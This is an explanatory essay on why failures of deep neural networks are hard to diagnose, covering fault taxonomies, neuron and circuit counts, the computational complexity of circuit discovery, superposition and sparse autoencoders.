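# Why failures of deep networks are hard to diagnose, and why the difficulty returns

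## What it takes to diagnose a failing network

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by a training procedure rather than on rules written by a programmer. These networks recognise faces, transcribe speech and, as large language models, write text and code. When they fail, the people who built them often cannot say why, even though they can read every number inside. Some researchers expect better tools to solve this problem. Others argue that better tools will not be enough, because the difficulty comes from the nature of deep networks or from how fast the field replaces them.

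### Weights, neurons and training

A neuron is the smallest working part of a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) gives a toy example with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and 1 output. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so there are 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections, each with its own weight. Large language models also have other kinds of components, but weights and activations mean the same thing in them.

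Weights, or parameters, stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. To a programmer, the weights look much like constants in a learned function, which is how *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from a Carnegie Mellon University software engineering course, describes them.

Training sets those constants, which usually start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would narrow the gap, and makes all those changes. It repeats this with other examples, many thousands or millions of times. Nobody chooses the individual weights or knows beforehand what a given neuron will end up responding to.

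One can understand the code that defines a network without understanding the trained network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines perfectly well. But the trained network consists of millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they grasp how it tells a cat from a dog. This is despite the access experimenters have. As the AI company Anthropic notes in an announcement of its interpretability research, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. They also know exactly what arithmetic the network performs, but they do not know why it produces the network's behaviour. Anthropic gives this as the reason why failures are hard to diagnose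 and fix.

### Failure, fault and diagnosis

Engineers who work on dependable computing have long distinguished failures from faults. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the wrong internal state that leads to the failure. For a network, a failure is any unwanted behaviour that someone can observe, such as a wrong answer, a drop in accuracy or a harmful action, and the fault is the condition that causes it. A fault can exist for years without causing a failure. The word "hypothesized" matters because people observe failures but have to infer faults.

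An ordinary software bug shows how well the inference can go. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a fault in binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Bloch's version, in Java's standard library, computed the middle position as (low + high) / 2. The type of integer it used has a maximum of about 2.1 billion, and a sum above that wraps round to a negative number. If low and high are both 1.5 billion, the "middle" comes out at roughly minus 647 million and the program stops with an error. This can happen only in lists of about a billion entries or more, so the fault went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

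After that, the diagnosis was about as good as a diagnosis gets. Programmers knew what the line should do (give the average of the two numbers, rounded down), which line failed (line 6), and which inputs made it fail. They also had a replacement, low + (high − low) / 2, which gives the same result as the old line whenever the old line was right. A programmer can write a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of a program, that gives the line two large numbers and compares the answer with the true average.

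*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses the example of a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs and mistakes a cat for a dog to argue that conventional bug fixing does not apply to such systems. The code that multiplies and adds is correct, so there is no faulty line to fix. Nobody specified what an individual neuron should compute, so nobody can write a unit test for it. The closest thing to a specification is the set of labelled photographs, which training never fits perfectly.

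A single wrong answer may not show a fault, since a customer may accept a network that errs once in 10,000 cases. Wiesbrock concludes that testers must read their results statistically. But the accuracy they measure depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose the network gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and a tester with the proportions reversed will measure 86%. If the contract requires 90%, they will disagree about whether the network has failed, though both tested it properly.

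The comparison makes ordinary software look a little easier to debug than it is, because Bloch's bug is unusually clear-cut. Many bugs in large programs involve multiple files and a specification that nobody wrote down, though a programmer can still hope to trace them to a specific line of code.

Diagnosis is also easy to confuse with the steps around it. Detecting a failure means noticing that it happens. Locating the fault means finding where its cause lies, explaining it means saying how the cause produces the failure, and repairing it means removing the failure without doing damage elsewhere. Success at one of these steps does not guarantee success at the next:

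- Benchmarks detect. They can reveal when a model fails and sometimes in what manner, but Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that they do not explain why, or how to fix it.
- Naming the kind of fault is hard even for software built to do it. In *Deep4ge* (2026), a collection of training runs for testing such software, a classifier that saw the whole course of training scored 0.381 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing in proportion to how common each fault is scored 0.141.
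- Locating is not repairing. Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, gave AI agents networks with planted faults and found that the agents usually located them, then often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet moved.
- Repairing is not explaining either. An engineer who retrains a network from scratch may get rid of a failure and never learn what caused it.

A diagnosis should be an account of a fault that correctly predicts which change removes the failure and what else that change affects. This standard demands more than a plausible story but less than complete understanding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, sets a similar standard for explanations of a network's mechanism. It requires proposing internal variables, deriving predictions from them, and intervening on the model to test those predictions. A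 diagnosis must also predict side effects because deleting enough of a network will stop almost any behaviour. Lee and colleagues complain that in current work, changing a feature (a direction among the activations that seems to stand for something) often alters several behaviours at once, which leaves the feature's role unclear.

Under this definition, a failure can be diagnosed without examining the network's neurons or weights. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed a researcher whose model did badly on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group. The researcher found datasets with many such names and retrained the model. The hypothesis behind this fix, that the training data held too few of those names, predicts that adding more should remove the failure. If the hypothesis also correctly predicts how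 the new data will affect accuracy on all the other names, it is a full diagnosis.

### Where a fault can lie

Some faults lie in the weights. *Mixed Signals* (2026) describes experiments on a small network that processes EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one case the experimenters multiplied one of the network's filters by 20, a change anyone looking through the weights can spot. In another they swapped the left and right electrodes in every spatial filter, and the weights still looked normal.

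Training data can be at fault too. *Mixed Signals* also describes a network trained on heart recordings in which an artefact appeared in 98% of the heart attack cases and 2% of the others. A network can do very well on such data by detecting only the artefact.

A third place where faults can occur is the code that trains a network or later feeds it data. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) attributes failures during training to configuration errors, implementation bugs and numerical instability. *Functional but unsafe machine learning*, a blog post from the geoscience company Agile Scientific, gives a simple example of a fault after training. A model is trained on gamma-ray readings rescaled to run from about −3 to +3, and then somebody forgets the rescaling and gives it a value of 75.

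Finally, the input can cause a failure. In the standard example, which Wiesbrock also cites, researchers altered a picture of a panda with a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon.

These places overlap. After training, the network for heart recordings has the shortcut in its weights, so it is correct to locate the fault in either the data or the weights, but each calls for a different repair. With the panda, one can blame the noise or the network's sensitivity to it. Avižienis and colleagues would say that an external fault does harm only where it meets an internal vulnerability. The symptom rarely shows where the fault is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, warns that unstable rewards or poor results in use can come from the problem definition, the algorithm, the implementation or the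 evaluation. It advises readers to find out which of these is at fault before they change the algorithm.

Many failures of deep networks have ordinary causes. A forgotten rescaling, for example, is a bug that ordinary debugging will find. The four researchers whom Zohra and Johnson interviewed named badly formatted or poor-quality input data as one of the most common sources of trouble, though such a small sample says little about proportions. The argument that diagnosis will remain hard is mostly about what training has put into the weights.

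### Three meanings of "persistently difficult"

People who call diagnosis persistently difficult can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

People who call the failures of deep networks hard to diagnose may mean that diagnosis is impossible in principle. Lillicrap and Kording raise the possibility that humans can't understand networks trained on complex tasks, and suggest that researchers look for ways to prove it. They also allow that people may understand such networks one day, or that a superhuman AI might understand what humans cannot. But understanding a whole network is much harder than diagnosing one failure, and a single good diagnosis would disprove the claim that no failure can be diagnosed.

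Or they may mean that diagnosis is possible but takes too much time, computing power or skilled labour for most of the failures that matter. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) mostly makes this argument. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can understand, and the essay calls the task probably "intractable" because a large model contains far more than a person can hold in mind. Such claims depend on current methods and resources, though, and a more efficient method can overturn them without any change in the networks.

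The remaining possibility is that single cases get solved but the task never ends. Bloch takes this view of ordinary software. He describes a bug in binary search that he understood completely and fixed in one line. He then recommends design, testing, formal methods and code review, but still says that bugs "will always be with us". New programs would keep bringing new bugs.

A distinction from software engineering helps sort out these meanings. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in software, and accidental ones, which come from how it is currently produced. High-level programming languages removed accidental difficulty, and by most estimates made programmers at least five times as productive. But such gains are limited by how much of the work accidental difficulties take up. If they take up half, removing all of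 them only doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires that they take up at least nine tenths. Brooks thought the share was well below that, and counted complexity and constant change among the essential properties of software. He still thought progress was possible, but not easy.

Each obstacle to diagnosing a network could be accidental or essential in Brooks's sense. Clumsy software for recording activations is plainly accidental. The quantity of knowledge in the weights looks essential, if Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of it comes from a complicated world and will not compress. The way networks spread that knowledge over their neurons could be either. Storing so much may require it, or it may look tangled only because researchers examine it neuron by neuron. Brooks's essay cannot settle this, because it concerns structures that people design, and nobody designed the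 inside of a network. Brooks also forecast only that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within ten years.

### The argument in five premises

The case for lasting difficulty is scattered over many works, with different aims. Reconstructed as one argument, it runs like this:

1. Deep networks have too many weights, and too many possible inputs, for anyone to check them all.
2. They spread their content over many units. Each neuron helps to represent many things and each thing involves many neurons, so reading neurons one by one does not reveal what the network is doing.
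3. They lack parts that people can isolate, understand and repair separately.
4. Experiments on a network leave rival explanations of its behaviour standing.
5. Developers replace models, and researchers replace methods, before knowledge about them accumulates.

Conclusion: failures of deep networks will remain difficult to diagnose.

Size alone would not be enough to make a network's failures hard to diagnose. Engineers cope with very large systems by reading them piece by piece, working on one part at a time, running experiments that eliminate wrong explanations, and building on what their predecessors found. Premises 2 to 5 each rule out one of these methods for deep networks. This makes the argument stronger than one based on size alone, but also easier to challenge. If engineers can isolate the part of a network that malfunctions, for instance, the number of weights in the rest matters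 much less.

The premises also support different versions of the conclusion. The first three are mainly about how much work diagnosis takes. The fourth could support the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but only in an extreme form, in which no experiment would separate the rival explanations. In its milder form, separating them takes more work than people usually do. The fifth supports the claim that the task is endless, even if every individual network were easy to diagnose given enough time.

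People who defend one premise do not necessarily accept the others. AI Frontiers comes closest to making the whole argument, emphasizing size and listing methods that disappointed, but it holds that engineers can make models safer without understanding their mechanisms. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* supports the third premise for dense networks, where it finds "no natural boundaries" between parts, but it says that the missing connections in sparse networks suggest some. Lee and colleagues defend the fourth as a criticism of current methods and hope that stricter standards will produce better ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) supports part of the fifth, arguing that research on a closed model expires when its owner retires the model, but it considers models with a fixed, known version a sound basis for research. Anthropic illustrates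 the second with one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the same announcement, however, the company reported that combinations of neurons were far easier to interpret, and judged that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

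## How far sheer size makes diagnosis hard

The premise about size is that more components take part in one behaviour than anyone can check. A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a neuron or something larger like an attention head, a part of a language model that brings information from earlier words to the current one. A high parameter count does not establish the premise, because most of the parameters may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Similarly, only one line of Java's large standard library mattered for Bloch's bug.

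### Parameter count and description length

Lillicrap and Kording use tic-tac-toe and Go to show that a huge number of possibilities can have a short or a long description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. They estimate that Go has about 10^1600 reasonably probable games (800 moves with 100 possibilities each), and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well. A few good rules for Go would still leave out a lot, because the remaining rules also carry much of the information.

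So the difficulty depends on description length, the length of the shortest account from which someone could predict the network's behaviour. It can be far smaller than the parameter count, but sometimes it is still too large for a person to understand. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, do not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters. Even the compressed versions make no sense to a human reader.

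A gas has a vast number of atoms, but we can predict a great deal about it from its temperature and pressure. This works because the atoms are interchangeable. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be summarized this way, since each brain cell may be unique. Neurons in a trained network are more like brain cells than atoms in this respect, because training gives each neuron its own weights.

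A diagnosis, however, only has to describe one failure, not a whole network. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, give an example in which that description is very short. They used a version of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, modified so that one answer was clearly correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got it right only 8% of the time. SHAP, a standard method that scores each word separately, gave the highest scores to the individual occurrences of "trolley", but changing them to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. The researchers' own method, SPEX, also measures the joint effects of groups of words, and it picked out the combination of the two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

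The size of GPT-4o mini was no obstacle here. The account names four words and correctly predicts which change removes the failure. But it is only part of a diagnosis, because an engineer could not learn from it which weights to change or what else changing them would affect.

### How many neurons take part

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides the best recent counts, covering 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the method keeps the most strongly activated neurons, sets the others to zero, and measures how much this raises the loss, a score for how far off the model's predictions are. The study measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. That limit comes from an earlier experiment on a single model by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability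 company.

Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token, follow the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
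|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the number of neurons needed grows more slowly than the number of parameters, but even the smallest number is more than a person could inspect for every token.

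These counts are probably too high, because a strongly active neuron doesn't necessarily have a large effect. A weakly active neuron can matter a lot if later weights amplify its output, and a better rule for choosing neurons might need fewer of them. The budget could also hide what an engineer is looking for, because it limits only the average rise in loss and so allows a large change on a few rare tokens.

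The results are harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few groups of neurons ("experts") and leave the rest idle. Goodfire's researchers kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts of one such model, but did not touch another expert that is always active. Inneratom-ai put the share at 18% with that expert included, or 12% when the method ranked all the active neurons together.

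The main problem is that the loss reflects everything that goes into predicting the next token, while the premise is about one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied one behaviour by looking for the neurons that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right form almost perfectly, and removing them nearly abolished that preference.

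The difference between 200 neurons and more than 100,000 is probably due in part to how the experimenters switched the other neurons off. Arora and colleagues set them to their average activation rather than to zero, which preserves whatever they contribute equally to every sentence. So the 200 neurons account for the choice between "is" and "are", but not for why the model produces a verb at all. An engineer diagnosing a failure usually wants to know why the model gave one answer rather than another, so this narrower question is often the right one.

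The count also depends on the unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the average circuit (a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour) in the model Gemma-2-2B had 2,242 neurons at one setting. It had only 226 parts when the experimenters used features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The shorter list requires training the dictionary first, and one set of dictionaries in the paper had 1.7 million entries, about seven times the number of neurons.

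Circuits are smaller still when counted in attention heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found circuits of 3 to 11 heads for simple abilities in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. One of these abilities is continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting B after A B … A. The circuits did not grow in step with the models. But the three largest models scored only 1% to 5% on Xu's artificial repetition test with all heads intact, so the scores had little room to fall when a head was removed, and the test could reveal little about whether other heads contribute.

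The premise is therefore true of everything that goes into predicting one token, but false of at least some narrow behaviours. It is unclear where typical failures fall between these extremes. Subject-verb agreement doesn't settle the question, because it is a simple piece of grammar that the model gets right, and a real failure may involve much more.

### What exhaustive testing would take

The simplest experiment on a component is ablation: switch it off, or replace its output, and see what changes. With n components this takes n tests. But two components may matter together when neither matters alone, for instance because each can do the other's work. Testing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 tests, and testing every possible subset takes 2^n. The table applies this to the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, for one token, at a speed of 1,000 tests per second:

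| Tests | 14,000 neurons | 286,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron alone | 14,000 (14 seconds) | 286,000 (5 minutes) |
| Every pair | 98 million (27 hours) | 41 billion (473 days) |
| Every group of three | 457 billion (14 years) | 3.9 quadrillion (over 120,000 years) |
| Every subset | a number with 4,215 digits | a number with 86,095 digits |

Faster computers help much less with testing combinations of components than with testing single ones. A computer 1,000 times faster can test 1,000 times as many single neurons in the same time. If the experimenter has to test every pair, it can handle only about 32 times as many neurons. If the experimenter has to test every subset, it can handle only about ten more neurons, because each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets (2^10 is 1,024).

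Testing every pair of neurons is easy in a small circuit. Arora's 200 neurons form 19,900 pairs, which would take 20 seconds to test. They also form about 10^60 subsets, so testing every subset is hopeless even in a circuit this small.

### What complexity theory adds

Exhaustive testing can take too long without finding circuits being a hard problem, because a faster method may exist. Sorting 1,000 names by trying every possible order would take far too long, for example, but computers use better methods and finish in an instant. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether there are better methods for finding circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They looked for algorithms whose running time on every possible network grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, such as n² or n³. They studied multi-layer perceptrons,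 which are plain layered networks like the one with 336 connections described earlier. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons.

For many natural questions no such algorithm exists, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are three of them:

- Is there a set of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on a particular input when all other neurons are off? This is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but that nobody knows a fast way of finding one in every case.
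- Is there a set of at most u neurons whose removal changes the output on a particular input? This is NP-complete as well.
- Is there a set of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on all inputs? This belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still, where even checking a proposed answer may take too long.

The questions remain hard even for shallow networks. Finding a circuit that is almost as small as possible is also hard, since no fast algorithm can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

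Adolfi and colleagues also found useful questions that are easy. One is to find a set of neurons that gives the right output on a particular input, along with one neuron that the set cannot do without. If an experimenter lines up all the neurons and removes them from the front, the output is unchanged before any are removed and different once all are gone (or else there would be nothing to explain). So at some point, removing one more neuron must change the output. The experimenter can find such a point by binary search, each time keeping the half of the line that must contain a change, and 19 tests are enough for 286,000 neurons. However, the resulting set may include thousands of neurons that contribute nothing.

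The negative results concern the worst case, showing that no fast algorithm works on every network, but the networks that training produces may be easier. One precedent is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, but existing programs for it work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the first two questions above can be translated into it, so researchers could use those programs to answer them.

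They nevertheless doubt that trained networks are so convenient. Existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour. This supports their doubt, but only weakly, because a crude method can fail on an easy problem.

A simpler reason the theorems may not matter much for diagnosis is that an engineer rarely needs the smallest circuit. If 200 neurons cause a failure, a list of 300 that includes them may be good enough.

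### Ways to avoid testing everything

Gradients have practically removed the problem of size for single components. The backward calculation used to adjust the weights in training can also measure how sensitive the output is to each neuron's activation. Multiplying this sensitivity by the difference in the neuron's activation between two inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", gives an estimate of the neuron's effect. One backward pass produces estimates for all neurons. Arora and colleagues found their 200 neurons with a method of this kind, whereas an older method took ten passes in their set-up. But such a method assumes that each neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, so it can miss effects that appear only when several neurons change together.

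Step-by-step search is another way to avoid enumeration. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a program that repeatedly removes connections that have little effect on the output and keeps the rest. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But repeated runs of such a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour.

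Researchers can also find joint effects without testing every pair. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask random subsets of components, typically about half at a time, and record the output. They then train a set of decision trees to predict the output from the mask, and use the trees to identify the important combinations. Random masks are good at exposing backups. If A and B can each do the same job, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A does change the output in the roughly half of tests where B is also masked.

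The researchers' rule of thumb is that the method needs two to eight times n log₂ n tests, where n is the number of components. For 286,000 neurons that is at most 41 million tests, a thousandth of the number of pairs. However, the rule may not hold at this scale. When the researchers applied the method inside a model, they treated only the attention heads of three layers at a time as components, and they aimed to remove as many heads as possible without losing accuracy on history questions.

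The method also works only if few combinations matter and each involves few components, and the smaller combinations inside an important one should be important too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, dropping one member from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. Those were combinations of words and image patches, though, and neurons may behave differently. For example, one neuron might raise a score when a second is active and lower it by the same amount when the second is inactive. The first neuron then has no effect on average, so the decision trees can easily miss the pair.

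### Leaving the labour to machines

AI can do much of the work that used to take people's time. *MechRL* (2026) describes an agent that learned by trial and error to find circuits for twelve behaviours, then found circuits for behaviours outside its training without a new search for each one. Work on single neurons can also be done in bulk. In November 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. These totals do not show whether each neuron has a meaning that a short explanation can capture.

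So the fact that nobody can read 286,000 neurons by hand is no longer a strong reason to think diagnosis is hard. In Brooks's terms, that difficulty was accidental. But extra labour has the same limit as extra computing speed. A thousand times as many agents can examine a thousand times as many neurons, but they still can't test every combination. They too need a shortcut, and how well one works depends on the network.

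### Side effects grow with size

Diagnosis must also predict what else a repair would affect, so a shortcut that finds the cause of a failure does not complete it. Making that prediction is closer to Adolfi's question about all inputs than to the questions about one input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to test. An engineer also can't assume that a small edit has small effects. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that altering a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities.

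If an engineer tries a repair on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and finds no damage, they can be about 95% confident that the repair harms fewer than one prompt in 1,000. The calculation is the same for a network of any size. However, it covers only the average over the mix of prompts sampled, so a repair could ruin a rare ability without the damage showing up in the sample. A larger model usually has more of these abilities, and testing ten times as many separately takes about ten times as many tests, unless the engineer has reason to believe that the repair cannot affect most of them.

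## Distributed representations and whether single neurons can be read

Knowing which neurons produce a behaviour does not help an engineer much unless they can also work out what those neurons do. The 200 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects might each have a function that can be described in a phrase, or each might be active for dozens of unrelated reasons. Researchers have discussed both possibilities since the 1980s and began arguing about them again in 2026.

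### Local and distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart distinguished two kinds of representation in their 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Ten on-off units can represent ten things locally, but up to 1,024 as patterns.

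They considered this an advantage, partly because it saves units. It also gives similar things similar patterns, so whatever a network learns about one carries over to the others. In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas like them too. The same property makes it harder for an engineer to correct a single fact, because changing how the network handles chimpanzees will probably affect gorillas.

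In another chapter of the same work, Smolensky described the idea geometrically. The activations of n units are a point in a space with one axis per unit. A concept is a direction in that space, and the direction need not line up with any axis.

A network might have two units, a and b, where a cat in the picture raises both equally and a car raises a and lowers b by the same amount. Unit a is then active for both cats and cars, so its activation alone doesn't show which is present. But half the sum of the two activations gives the strength of "cat", and half the difference, a minus b, gives the strength of "car". If "cat" has strength 3 and "car" has strength 1, a is at 4 and b is at 2, and the calculation returns (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Distribution by itself therefore loses no information, but reading the network requires finding the right combinations of units.

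### More features than dimensions

That works because the two directions are at right angles. A plane has room for only two such directions, and a network with n units has room for only n. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. The overlap may do little harm, because most features are absent from most inputs. A text about Byzantine coins rarely mentions knitting patterns, so the features for these two subjects can share some units.

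The cost is easy to calculate. Write f_i for the strength of feature i and w_i for its direction, a vector of length 1. The activations are the sum of all the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. To read feature j, take the dot product of the activations with w_j. The result is

f_j + Σ f_i (w_i · w_j), summed over every feature i other than j.

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is interference from the other features.

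Suppose two neurons represent five features, whose directions are 72 degrees apart in a plane. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Each feature is either present, with strength 1, or absent, and the next layer counts a feature as present if it reads above 0.5. These are the readings for three inputs:

| Features present | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
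|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 0° and 72° | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 0° and 144° | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The next layer gets the first two inputs right. But when the features at 0 and 144 degrees are both present, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the absent feature at 72 degrees reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, so the network misses both present features and detects the absent one.

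Both neurons compute correctly, and the failures come from how the five directions are arranged. A tester who tries the features one at a time will never see a failure, and half of the ten possible pairs also work. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the network fails on about one input in 2,000.

Adjusting the thresholds doesn't fix this. If an engineer lowers the threshold for the feature at 0 degrees to 0.15, the network will detect it in this input, but also whenever one of its neighbours is present alone. And if features can vary in strength, nobody can tell from these two neurons which features are present, because the features at 0 and 144 degrees at full strength produce the same activations as the feature at 72 degrees at strength 0.62.

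Five features in two dimensions is an extreme case, though. Llama 3.1 8B passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next, and two random directions in a space that large typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. With 100 other features present at strength 1, the positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, typically leaving interference of about 0.16, which is rarely enough to hide a feature. But if the model stored 100,000 features in random directions, about 70 absent ones would appear to be present at a strength above 0.5 by chance. Training may well find better arrangements than random ones.

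Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against confusing this observation with superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Another is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as in the example of the cat and the car. Engineers would much prefer that explanation, because they could then read the features without interference.

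### From distribution to difficult diagnosis

When a network fails, an engineer can record which neurons were active. If every neuron takes part in many features, the engineer can't tell from this record which features were present, or which of them led to the failure. Editing a neuron is also risky, because it alters every other feature the neuron helps represent. Superposition would add failures like the one above, in which no single neuron is at fault.

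Walid Saba takes the argument much further in an article for Communications of the ACM, concluding that nobody can ever explain what a deep network does. Saba argues that an explanation requires the network's internal parts to mean something, and that meaning requires being able to recover a compound's components, as one can with a sentence whose grammar is known. According to Saba, networks combine their inputs by adding them up, so the inputs cannot be recovered. Saba gives the example of a neuron with two inputs and an activation of 0.87, which infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could produce.

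The arithmetic is right, but an engineer does not have to work backwards from the sum, because the weights stay fixed after training and the engineer can record the inputs. If the weights are 1.1 and 0.8 and the inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, the two inputs contributed 0.55 and 0.32, and the other ways of reaching 0.87 are irrelevant. Ordinary programs discard information in the same way. Nobody can recover low and high from their sum in Bloch's binary search, yet programmers diagnosed that bug without difficulty.

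This reply doesn't answer all of Saba's argument. Knowing that one input contributed 0.55 is useful only if the engineer knows what that input stands for, and Saba holds that a hidden unit alone cannot represent anything people would recognise. Experiments can test this, because it is a claim about what training produces. The premise about taking compounds apart comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 criticism of neural networks as models of the mind. Being able to take compounds apart may be a fair requirement for a theory of thought, but an engineer diagnosing a failure only has to predict which change removes it and what else that change affects.

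### What sparse autoencoders were meant to fix

For several years, many interpretability researchers held a milder view than Saba's, that single neurons are mostly unreadable but the right combinations of them can be read. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is the most natural unit of computation in a network but not "a natural unit for human understanding". In Anthropic's small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

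Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the right combinations automatically. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations and computes strengths for a large number of candidate features. Arora and colleagues, for example, used eight times as many features as the vector had dimensions. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. Training pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers hope that this restriction makes the features meaningful. If cats often appear without cars, the description of those activations that uses the fewest features has a single feature pointing in the "cat" direction.

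If this worked perfectly, it would remove much of the difficulty. An engineer could see which features were present when the network failed, then change one without changing the others. Eight months after the one-layer experiment, Anthropic (2024) reported that the method also extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models.

However, the features only approximate the network, sometimes poorly. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), replacing the activations at one layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct might include the cause of a failure. Arora and colleagues add that one concept can split across several features, and that one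 feature can absorb part of another's role, so features can be polysemantic too. Different training runs can also produce different dictionaries.

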